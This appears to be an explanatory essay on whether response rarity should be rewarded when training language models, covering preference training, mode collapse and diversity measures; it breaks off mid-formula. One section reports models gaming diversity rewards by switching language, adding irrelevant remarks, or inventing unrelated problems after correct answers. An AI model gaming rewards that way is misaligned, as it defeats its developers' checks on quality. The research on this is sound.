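# Should rarity count as a reason to prefer one aligned AI response over another?

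## The question and the background it needs

A large language model assigns a probability to every response it could give to a prompt, and software draws one each time a user sends the prompt, so the same prompt can get different responses. Developers train models to make some responses more probable, usually because they are more helpful, more honest or less harmful than the alternatives. A response that meets set standards on these counts for its prompt is an *aligned response*. Many prompts have more than one aligned response, and the question is whether rarity is a reason to prefer one over another.

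In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sent the request "Write a metaphor about time" fifty times to each of fifteen models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 750 responses, 604 compared time to a river and 22 compared it to a glacier. (The counts overlap because some responses offered several metaphors.) Suppose one model has written a competent metaphor of each kind. Both do what the user asked, neither misleads anyone, and neither can do any harm, so helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness give a developer no reason to train the model towards the glacier. If the glacier metaphor is better, the reason to prefer it is its quality, not its rarity, so the hard case is the one where the two are equally good.

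### How preferences enter training

A chat model starts out as a *base model*, which has learned to continue text by predicting it piece by piece and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the training that follows into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on instructions paired with good answers. Preference fine-tuning uses judgements about which of several answers is better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks, such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the result.

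Preference fine-tuning begins with sampling. A model writes two or more responses to one prompt, and a person, or another model standing in for one, marks the better. That gives a preference pair: a chosen response and a rejected one. In the classic recipe developers use many such pairs to train a *reward model*, which gives any response a score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns scores into predictions about the judge:

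probability that the judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The predicted probability that a person prefers one response to another is 50% when their scores are equal and 88% when it leads by two points. The reward model can then score far more responses than people could read, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

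Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model, which avoids an extra round of training, as *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. The *policy* is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses, and the *reference model* is the model as it was before the current round of training. DPO scores a response by how much more probable it is under the policy than under the reference model. It then adjusts the policy so that the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one.

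DPO is still in use. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a DPO stage built on the idea that a pair's value for training depends mainly on the gap in quality between its two responses. The river and the glacier have no such gap. Whoever labelled that pair would be choosing at random or by personal taste, and training would push the model toward whichever response they chose.

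In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, say eight, and a reward model or an automatic check scores each one. Training subtracts the group's average from each score, then raises the probability of responses above the average and lowers that of responses below it. If seven river responses and one glacier response all score the same, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. To favour the glacier response, a developer would have to add to its score.

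Preference training commonly also includes a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The larger the penalty's coefficient, the closer the policy stays to where it began and the less the scores can change it.

### Rarity, novelty, diversity and surprise

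Researchers use several words for unusualness, and they use them inconsistently. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) attributes this inconsistency to researchers leaving their goals unstated, since variation between answers counts as error when the question is factual and as creativity when the user wants ideas. Four notions of unusualness need to be separated before anyone can say whether one of them is worth rewarding.

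*Rarity* is how seldom a response, or one like it, occurs in a stated comparison group. The same response can be rare in one group and common in another. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a fruit, and 3 of their 828 answers were "orange". In a published survey of people, 14% gave "orange" as their first answer.

*Novelty* is difference from what came before in a stated record. Only the first glacier metaphor in a collection is novel, even if models rarely produce one. *Diversity* is a property of a set of responses, not of a single response. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Durian is an unusual answer when the question simply asks for a fruit, but a set of answers that is nearly half durian is not very diverse.

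*Surprise* depends on what somebody expected. Information theory has a related quantity, surprisal, which is −log₂ of a response's probability. If the shares in the metaphor experiment are taken as probabilities, the river has a surprisal of about 0.3 bits and the glacier about 5.1. Surprisal only puts rarity on another scale, and a reader's actual surprise may be quite different. When told to pick any word, the 105 models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. In ordinary text, however, it is only the 113th most common of the 122 words they gave, so someone who asks once may well find it charming and unexpected.

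### Three roles rarity might play

Rarity could be an *independent reason* to prefer a response, which can outweigh other merits, a *multiplier*, which enlarges whatever merit the response already has, or a *tie-breaker*, which decides only between responses that are otherwise equal. To illustrate the difference with an invented example, suppose each response is a metaphor with a quality score out of 10 and a rarity between 0 and 1. As an independent reason, rarity adds four times its value to the quality score. As a multiplier, it multiplies the score by one plus half its value, so a rarity of 1 adds 50%.

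| Metaphor for time | Quality | Rarity | Independent reason | Multiplier | Rank with tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glacier | 8 | 0.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 1 |
| River | 8 | 0.1 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 2 |
| Kiln | 7 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 3 |
| Filing cabinet | 5 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 4 |

All three rules rank the glacier above the river, but they rank the other responses differently. If rarity is an independent reason, even the mediocre filing cabinet ranks above the river. If it is a multiplier, the kiln rises but the filing cabinet stays at the bottom, and a response with no merit would gain nothing. If it is a tie-breaker, a worse response never ranks above a better one.

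Anyone who treats rarity as an independent reason has to say how much helpfulness is worth giving up for it. Using rarity only as a tie-breaker looks much easier to defend, because rarity then only has to be a better guide than a coin toss. In practice, though, reward models give scores with many decimal places, so exact ties hardly ever occur, and somebody has to decide how close two scores must be to count as equal. If the margin is generous, rarity starts to override small but real differences in quality, and so becomes an independent reason.

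Most people who favour unusual responses value them as a *means* to some other benefit. A user who asks for a fifth idea gains nothing from a repeat of the fourth, and a search for the solution to a hard problem may succeed only by trying something unlikely. In these cases, rarity matters only as far as it brings that benefit about. Someone who values rarity *for itself* would prefer the glacier metaphor even when nothing follows from its being rare, as when one user wants a single metaphor, makes no later requests, and nobody else asks. Experiments can test whether rarity brings the benefits claimed for it, but not whether it has value of its own.

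### How much models repeat themselves

The question matters mainly because models don't spread their responses evenly over the good ones. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested twenty models on 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers. They wrote 100 of the prompts and took 1,000 from real ChatGPT conversations. Each model answered each prompt ten times. The researchers then counted distinct answers, treating two as the same unless a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. To apply this test, they used a classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs, which agreed with human labels on 79% of a held-out set.

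GPT-4o gave 2.88 distinct answers in ten on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. Small models gave more, with Llama 3.2 1B reaching 6.74. To measure usefulness as well as variety, Zhang and colleagues also computed a score that credits each answer with its quality only if it differs from the earlier ones, and gives later answers less weight because users may have stopped asking. Ten different answers rated 8 each score 8, while ten copies of one such answer score about 1.8. Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27, because many of its varied answers were poor. This scoring is a clear case of valuing difference as a means, since a new answer raises the score only through what it offers the user.

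Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 hand-written prompts. When asked to name one winner of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, they named seven different people between them. Four of the five GPT-4o responses printed in the paper name Maryam Mirzakhani. All of these answers are correct, so this is a clear case of equally good responses. Three leading models roughly matched the human group's variety when their earlier answers stayed in the conversation and the user asked for a different one. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much variety users want. All five printed responses on the best car to buy in 2023 recommend the same Toyota, and a buyer may prefer an adviser who sticks to one recommendation.

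In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured repetition within and across models. They took 100 requests from a collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests by real users and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They compared the responses using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A similarity near 1 means that two texts are very close. The average similarity among one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Researchers call this pattern *mode collapse*, in which a model's probability concentrates on a few responses although others are as good.

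Jiang and colleagues compared the 0.8 figure with the similarity of randomly paired responses, which is 0.1 to 0.2, but almost any two answers on the same topic would exceed that. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter comparison: responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were still unusually similar, but by less than the first comparison suggests. In the fifteen newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, responses from the same model still had an average similarity of 0.805. Schaeffer and colleagues also object that nobody had collected human answers to the same requests. People have compared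 time to a river since antiquity, and a model that does so may only be reflecting them.

The one-word census partly answers both objections. Parikh gave each of the 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each and counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. The panel includes models released up to early October 2026, among them GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers to "Name a tree", and in 28 of the 96 categories a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. For 20 categories, older survey data recorded the first answers American students gave. In those categories, the favourite answer made up 69% of responses among models and 36% among people; for trees, 31% of the students said oak. The comparison is imperfect because the students, surveyed around 2004, were listing as many examples as they could. One-word answers are also very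 different from essays or advice. Still, the models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories, which the choice of survey would not easily explain.

Post-trained models repeat themselves more than their base models. *Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. Parikh tracked it through the published stages of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, and found that it fell from 3.19 bits per category in the base model to 1.35 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.09 at the end, roughly the equivalent of going from nine equally likely answers to two. Base models do not answer questions neatly, which inflates the first figure somewhat. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a similar collapse when they asked two other open models for random numbers. The base models' choices shifted with the wording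 of the request, but after supervised fine-tuning the wording hardly mattered. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that fine-tuning brings out a convergence latent in the base model.

The evidence is less clear on whether different companies' models are growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between answers from different providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On everyday open-ended requests it barely changed, from 0.34 to just above 0.32. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured 25 features of responses, including wording, layout and sentence structure. On most of the features that changed between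 2024 and 2026, each model's own responses grew more alike and less like those of other models. The two findings are compatible because most of the features in the second study concern form, while the first measured overall meaning, which is what matters in a choice between a river and a glacier.

Repetition would be no loss if the common response were always the best one. To test whether it is, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements on each of many responses and pairs of responses. People often disagreed about which of two responses was better, and different responses to the same request often had similar average ratings. Reward models matched human ratings noticeably less well on these similarly rated responses, so a tie-breaker would have to work where the scores are least reliable. Current training can also favour one of two responses that people rate alike, because a reward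 model can score them quite differently and the policy learns from those scores.

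## How rarity is measured, and against what

Rarity is relative to a comparison group, so the choice of group decides which responses a reward for rarity favours. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to invent random people with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. It named more than 10% of them Astrid, a name that is rare among real people. A reward for rarity would therefore discourage Astrid if it compared names with the model's other answers, but encourage it if it compared them with the names of real people.

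### Choosing a comparison group

The model's own samples are the easiest group to use, because methods such as GRPO already draw several responses to each prompt. This comparison also corrects itself, since the glacier metaphor loses its advantage once it becomes common among the samples. But the groups are small. A response with a probability of 30% turns up exactly once in eight samples about a fifth of the time, and it then looks as rare as a one-in-a-thousand response that also turns up once. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes another limit of its own measure, which compares only solutions to the same problem and so can't detect whether a model relies on the same idea in every problem.

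A developer could instead measure rarity with the reference model, which assigns a probability to any response without further sampling. But the reference model stays fixed during a round of training, so a response that was rare at the start keeps its bonus however common it becomes. With a large enough bonus, the model could end up repeating the glacier as often as it used to repeat the river.

Comparing a phrase with a model's training text shows whether the model could have copied it. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Death of the Novel(ty)* for two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, whose training texts contain 2.6 and 4.2 trillion *tokens* (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes). Outsiders can't do the same for a model whose developer keeps its training text private.

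Human opinion is harder to use, since somebody has to choose whom to survey and then survey them. A view that is rare in one country may be common in another. For a user who wants a fresh idea, the most relevant comparison is with what that user has already seen, but developers rarely know this. Even a full chat history leaves out everything the user has read elsewhere.

The training methods described below all measure rarity against the model's own samples or probabilities, largely because these are easy to get. A response that counts as rare by these measures may therefore be a cliché to the person who reads it.

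### Probabilities and word counts

The most direct measure of a response's rarity is its surprisal, introduced earlier, which is its negative log-probability. Lanchantin and colleagues used it as one way to pick the most unusual of several acceptable responses. A model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Since each of these is below 1, adding text nearly always makes a response less probable.

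Take a response of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and another of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. The short response has a surprisal of 10 bits and the long one 15.2 bits, so the long one counts as rarer even though almost every word in it was predictable. *Length normalisation* divides the total by the number of tokens:

length-normalised rarity = −log₂(probability of the response) / (number of tokens)

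The short response now scores 1 bit per token and the long one 0.15, which reverses the order. A model can game the plain score by rambling, and the normalised score by packing a short answer with odd words or misspellings.

*Inverse word frequency* is simpler still. It gives a response a lower score the more often its words occur among the samples. Lanchantin and colleagues applied it to the invented people, where each part of the answer is one word, and it worked about as well as probability did. It would work less well for metaphors, because a model could raise its score by replacing "river" with "stream" without adding a new idea.

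### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Measures based on exact wording can even rank two answers in the wrong order. Suppose a model gives one answer half the time, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, and another answer 1% of the time, always in the same words. Each wording of the common answer has a probability of 0.05%, or a surprisal of 11 bits, while the uncommon answer has a surprisal of only 6.6 bits, so the common answer looks rarer. Adding up the probabilities of the 1,000 wordings corrects the order, because the common answer then has a surprisal of 1 bit.

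Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe this problem in multiple-choice tests. When GPT-3 had to name the most populous nation in North America, it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" got the higher probability, because few people write the other country's name that way. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a formula for the size of the effect, which subtracts the probability of an answer's listed wording from the total probability of all equivalent wordings. In the invented example above, the difference is 0.5 − 0.0005, so the listed wording has almost none of the common answer's probability.

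Nobody can list every wording of a long response, so researchers sample several responses and group those that say the same thing in different words into *semantic clusters*. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure a model's uncertainty over meanings for the same reason. Responses in smaller clusters can then be counted as rarer.

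The table shows how three measures score eight hypothetical metaphors for time, of which five use a river, two use a thief and one uses a glacier. The example assumes that two metaphors have a similarity of 1 if they use the same image and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | River (5) | Thief (2) | Glacier (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse cluster size | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Share of the other samples that differ | 3/7 | 6/7 | 1 |
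| One minus the greatest similarity to any other sample | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Hu and colleagues measure rarity by *inverse cluster size*, 1/f^α, where f is the size of the cluster and α, a number from 0 to 1, sets how strongly rarity counts. The table uses α = 1. With α = 0.5, the river would score 0.45 and the thief 0.71.

The *share of the other samples that differ* comes from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Each river metaphor scores 3/7 because it differs from three of the seven other responses. The glacier scores 2.3 times as much as a river on this measure and five times as much on inverse cluster size. Inverse cluster size gives every cluster a total of 1, however many members it has. On the other measure, the five rivers together score 15/7, more than the two thieves (12/7) or the glacier (1), so the most common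 idea still receives the most credit in total.

The share of differing samples is a special case of *average distance*, in which two responses are either the same or different. With embeddings, distance becomes a matter of degree, and a model can score higher with fewer ideas. If distance runs from 0 for identical embeddings to 1 for opposite ones, with unrelated embeddings at 0.5, eight unrelated responses have an average distance of 0.5. If the model instead repeats two opposite ideas four times each, every response is at distance 1 from four of the other seven, and the average rises to 0.57.

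Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained a model to recommend a city to visit. Trained on quality alone, it recommended Tokyo 97 times out of 100. When they added a reward for the average distance between responses, it recommended New Orleans 48 times, Asheville 37 times, and Budapest or Barcelona the rest of the time. When they instead scored each group of responses on the volume its embeddings span, which shrinks towards zero when responses are near-copies, the model recommended eleven cities. It still recommended Budapest 45 times out of 100.

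*One minus the greatest similarity to any other sample* also closes the loophole, because it uses only a response's nearest neighbour. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a training method that uses half of this quantity, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. A response with even one close copy scores close to zero, so a model can't raise its score by repeating two distant ideas. However, the score doesn't depend on how many copies there are. In the table, the thief scores no higher than the river, although the thief is less than half as common.

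A model can still raise its nearest-neighbour score by making a response differ from the others in ways that don't improve it. Examples in *Forty Shades of Blue* include switching language, needless length, broken formatting and irrelevant text. The paper's method subtracts points for excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting, and gives the distance reward only to responses that pass a quality check.

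### New wording and new methods

Sorting responses into clusters requires deciding which differences count. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with three solutions to x² − 5x + 6 = 0, all of which find that x is 2 or 3. Two use the quadratic formula, but one writes out x = (5 ± √(25 − 24))/2 and the other goes straight to x = (5 ± 1)/2. The third factors the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0. A measure based on tokens or embeddings may treat all three as different, although only the third uses a different method. Hu and colleagues therefore have a larger language model sort solutions by their overall plan and ignore notation, rearranged algebra and length. If it sorts these three correctly, the two that use the formula score 1/2 each and the third scores 1.

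That is a sensible rule for a researcher who wants a model to explore many methods. But a student stuck on the algebra may learn more from the extra line of working than from a new method. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) argue that what counts as a meaningful difference depends on the task. They showed 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses to eleven people, who marked each pair as meaningfully different or not. They then compared several measures with the majority view, using a correlation in which 1 would mean perfect agreement.

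| Measure | Correlation with people's judgements |
|---|---|
| Differences in vocabulary | 0.63 |
| Distance between embeddings | 0.78 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 |
| Language models told which differences matter for the task | 0.90 to 0.94 |

The NoveltyBench classifier did worst on questions with several correct answers, such as a request to name one Spanish-speaking country, where its correlation was 0.13. These results favour telling the judge what to look for, but they rest on only 15 pairs for each type of task. Jain and colleagues also left out mathematical problem-solving because the annotators lacked the training. Their study therefore can't show whether a language model reliably distinguishes one method of solving an equation from another, as Hu and colleagues need it to.

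Li and colleagues trained classifiers to decide whether two responses mean the same thing. The classifier for everyday requests agreed with human labels on 78% of held-out examples. The one for mathematics reached 89%, but its labels came from another language model. Classification errors do disproportionate harm. If a classifier wrongly separates one of five river metaphors from the rest, that metaphor is alone in its cluster and gets the highest possible score. A model could also learn to cause these errors, for example by adding unnecessary steps to a familiar method so that the classifier treats it as new.

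### What happens when models train on these measures

Li and colleagues tested how much harm a crude measure can do. Their method, called Darling, multiplies a response's quality score by the share of other samples that differ from it in meaning. For comparison, they replaced that share with a count of unusual word sequences:

rarity = (four-word sequences that appear only in this response) / (all four-word sequences in this response)

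The experiments used a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on mathematics problems and tested on four sets of competition problems. A program checked whether each final answer was correct. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 measures ordinary accuracy and pass@128 measures how often the model finds the answer at least once in 128 attempts.

| Training reward | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
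|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.32% | 50.17% |
| Correctness only | 23.40% | 53.42% |
| Correctness × unusual word sequences | 22.49% | 54.46% |
| Correctness × difference in meaning (Darling) | 26.91% | 61.04% |

Rewarding unusual word sequences made single answers slightly less accurate than rewarding correctness alone. It raised pass@128 by one point, but this is weak evidence of wider exploration, because scores rose on two of the four test sets and fell on the other two, and three of the sets contain only 30 problems each. Darling produced much larger gains in both single-answer accuracy and pass@128.

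Li and colleagues read the responses and found that the model often switched to another language or added remarks about the problem's difficulty. In one example, it gave its final answer, 8, and then discussed which parts had been tough, what it had learned and how hard it would rate the question. These additions don't help solve the problem, but they raise the score because few other responses contain the same sentences.

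Using embeddings did not prevent this kind of gaming. Chen and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic problems with two rewards. One was for correct final answers, and the other was for the volume spanned by the embeddings of a group of responses, the measure that had produced eleven cities. The model learned to answer correctly and then add something unrelated. After working out that a girl called Gretchen had 110 coins, it started on a different problem about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. The researchers then multiplied the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that irrelevant text would earn less. The model got round this too. After correctly adding up the time that a man called Bobby spent on lunches and breaks, it invented and solved a problem about walking Bobby's dog.

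*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) recommends capping the diversity reward and giving it only to correct solutions. The cap limits how much a model can gain from padding. Restricting the reward to correct solutions would not have stopped the padding in these examples, because the padding came after correct answers. The word-sequence experiment in effect already had this restriction, since it multiplied rarity by a score that was zero for wrong answers. Chen and colleagues found that the problem disappeared when a reward model judged the whole response, rather than a program checking only the final answer. A reward for rarity therefore needs a quality check that covers everything the model writes.

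### Random noise and interesting answers

Researchers met a similar problem years earlier, when they trained software agents to explore simulated worlds. To make the agents curious, they had each one predict what it would see next and rewarded it when the prediction was wrong, assuming that mistakes mark the places where there is something left to learn. This method can fail when the world contains a television that shows random images. The agent can never learn to predict the next image, so it keeps getting rewarded and may stay in front of the screen instead of exploring. This is called the *noisy TV problem*. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), which added such a television to a maze, explains that even an agent with a perfect model of its world would seek out whatever is most random.

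Counting how often something has occurred doesn't solve the problem either. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares several rewards in a simulated world where some locations behave randomly. Rewarding prediction errors failed completely. A bonus for rarely visited places also wasted much of the agent's time, because it shrank at the same rate whether or not the agent could learn anything there. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes an early remedy, which was to reward only errors that shrink with experience, since pure noise never becomes more predictable.

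A later approach ignored everything the agent could not influence, such as a television playing by itself. It failed when researchers gave the agent a remote control, because the agent could then produce the noise. A language model is always in this position, since it writes the text that earns the reward. If it ends every answer with a random string of letters, each answer is extremely improbable and no two are alike, so they would still look rare when compared with a record of earlier responses. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) similarly notes that a television that shuffles a few preset images need not distract an agent forever, but one with an endless supply of new images could.

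A string of random letters is improbable but doesn't stay interesting for long, so improbability is not the same as interest. Saakyan and colleagues measured how far the two differ in ordinary prose. They collected 8,618 ratings from 26 professional writers, who read passages of fiction by people and by language models. An expression counted as creative if the reader found it sensible, suited to its context and original. The researchers also calculated how improbable each expression was, given the word sequences in the models' training text.

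Readers did not find the expression creative in about 91% of the ratings for the most improbable quarter of expressions. But they called an expression original in only about 7% of all ratings, so the 91% is weaker evidence against the measure than it seems. Improbability did help to predict creativity, as the odds that a reader found an expression creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation of improbability. Still, about a quarter of the creative expressions were less improbable than average. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses only common words in a common order. GPT-5's phrase about "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was far more improbable, but a reader judged that it did not work in its context.

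Saakyan and colleagues also found that in the human passages, improbable expressions fit their context as often as others did. A professional writer usually has a reason for choosing an unusual phrase, so a reader may learn something from its rarity about the thought behind it. In the passages by the two OLMo models, however, the more improbable an expression was, the less likely it was to fit, and the more likely it was to be a mistake.

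## How standard training already treats rare responses

Standard training treats rare and common responses differently even when rarity isn't part of the reward. The usual objective has one part that favours rare responses and another that penalises them. The learning process also tends to make common responses even more common, and human raters seem to prefer familiar text. Supporters of a reward for rarity can therefore argue that it would only offset an existing bias.

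### The two halves of the KL penalty

Preference training usually looks for the policy that maximises

average score − β × (KL divergence from the reference model)

where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. The divergence compares two probabilities for each response, one under the policy and one under the reference model. It is the natural logarithm of their ratio, averaged over the policy's own responses. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference between two logarithms, so the penalty splits in two:

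−β × KL = β × (average surprisal under the policy) − β × (average surprisal under the reference model)

The first average is the policy's entropy, which rewards responses that are rare under the current policy. The second is the *cross-entropy*, which penalises responses that are rare under the reference model.

Suppose the reference model compares time to a river 90% of the time and to a glacier 10% of the time. If training has lowered the glacier comparison to 2%, its surprisal is 3.9 under the policy and 2.3 under the reference model (using natural logarithms), so the penalty's two terms together add 1.6β to its score. If training has raised it to 30%, its surprisal under the policy is 1.2, and its score falls by 1.1β. The penalty therefore rewards rarity only in responses that have become rarer than they were in the reference model.

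The same reasoning shows where training would settle if it worked perfectly. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective, so the score minus β × ln(policy probability / reference probability) must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

policy probability ∝ reference probability × e^(score/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". When two responses have equal scores, the exponential cancels and their odds stay exactly as they were in the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that this holds for any value of β, so weakening the penalty does nothing for an equally good but less common response. Standard training thus already has a tie-breaker, which is how common each response was before.

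The formula is very sensitive to differences in score. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a 0.1-point lead multiplies a response's odds by e^100, or more than 10^43. If a reward model scored two metaphors at 8.0 and 7.9, they would be almost tied in quality, yet the best policy would practically never use the second.

### How a small majority becomes a near certainty

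Scores usually come from human preferences, so the next step is to see what the formula does to a divided group of raters. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work this out for two responses. Let p be the share of raters who prefer the river to the glacier. A reward model that fits their judgements perfectly predicts p, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means

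p = e^(river's score) / (e^(river's score) + e^(glacier's score))

The share who prefer the glacier, 1 − p, has the same denominator. So e^score is proportional to p for the river and to 1 − p for the glacier. Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

probability of the river ∝ its reference probability × p^(1/β)

probability of the glacier ∝ its reference probability × (1 − p)^(1/β)

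According to Slocum and colleagues, β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the odds implied by raters' preferences to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer the river, the two metaphors start out equally likely, and β is 0.1, training turns odds of 4 to 1 into 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one, and the policy writes the river 99.9999% of the time.

The table gives the river's share for other cases, again with equal reference probabilities.

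| Raters who prefer the river | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The 55% row matters most because it describes two responses of nearly equal merit. Hardly anyone would defend, on principle, turning a 55–45 split over a metaphor into 88–12. Whether a view held by 20% of people should get 20% of the responses is a separate moral question.

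Slocum and colleagues also apply the result to synonyms, arguing that training would pick one of two words nearly all the time even if a person has no strong preference between them. The argument requires at least a slight preference. If raters are split exactly evenly, the formula just preserves the reference model's odds, lopsided or not.

The best policy gives some probability to every response that the reference model could produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. This is true only if mode collapse means that a response's probability falls to exactly zero. In the 80% case, the glacier keeps some probability, but a user would have to ask about a million times to see it.

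### Separating the two halves

A larger β would soften the effect, but it would also tie the policy more closely to the reference model, because one coefficient controls both halves of the penalty. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. This is a little misleading, since without the penalty the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Their remedy does address the real problem, which is that the two halves share a coefficient.

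*Soft Preference Learning* gives each half its own coefficient:

average score + λ × entropy − β × cross-entropy

Ordinary training is the special case in which λ equals β. The best policy for two responses now has the form

policy probability ∝ (reference probability)^(β/λ) × p^(1/λ)

With λ = 1 and equal reference probabilities, a response that 80% of raters prefer appears 80% of the time. The method is in effect ordinary training plus a reward for rarity, equal to (λ − β) times a response's surprisal under the current policy. Because it measures rarity by exact wording, a common idea with many wordings can look rare, as described earlier. It raises the probability of unlikely responses, both good and bad. But it ranks responses by probability in the same order as ordinary training, so the most likely response stays the same.

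Developers who want more variety without retraining usually raise the sampling *temperature*, which flattens the probabilities of each next token. A long response has many chances to include an odd token, and a single odd token can derail the rest. Soft Preference Learning flattens the probabilities of whole responses instead. Slocum and colleagues illustrate the difference with two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. Both example stories from a model trained with DPO are about a Dr. Amelia and her father. At a temperature of 1.4, one story breaks down into fragments of computer code. With Soft Preference Learning and λ set to twice β, the stories feature a Dr. Alanna and a Dr. Emma Hughes and are readable but clumsy.

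For a broader test, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on a public set of human preferences and compared the methods on three measures of quality and three of diversity. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature for all nine pairings of these measures. When they also allowed DPO three common rules for discarding unlikely tokens, Soft Preference Learning still did better on six. Quality fell as λ grew, though responses mostly stayed coherent.

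Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, while the new method helped on hard problems with many attempts. On the hardest grade-school problems, the new method beat DPO by 10% at 128 attempts and needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. One would expect this if the extra variety makes each attempt somewhat less accurate but the attempts less repetitive.

The method also improved *calibration*, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU, DPO made the model more overconfident than it was before preference training. Increasing λ reversed this and eventually made the model better calibrated than it was at the start, with similar accuracy. So the near certainty that training produces is partly unjustified, at least on questions of fact.

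These gains came from settings well short of proportional representation. With β at 0.1 and λ at 0.2, the setting used for the doctor stories, a response that 80% of raters prefer would still get 99.9% of the probability against a rival that was equally likely before training. Going further hurts quality, and Slocum and colleagues suggest rater error as a reason. Raters in their data disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of this to random error. If 20% of raters prefer a worse response by mistake, a policy that writes it 20% of the time reproduces their mistake. Giving the majority's choice more than its proportional share then works like a majority vote, which is often more accurate than any single rater.

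### Common answers get more reinforcement

The formulas so far describe where training would end up, but the route matters too. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study training that maximises the average score. A model can learn only from responses it produces, so a common response gets more updates than a rare one. If each response has its own adjustable parameter, the odds between responses A and B change as follows:

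growth rate of ln(probability of A / probability of B) = (probability of A × advantage of A) − (probability of B × advantage of B)

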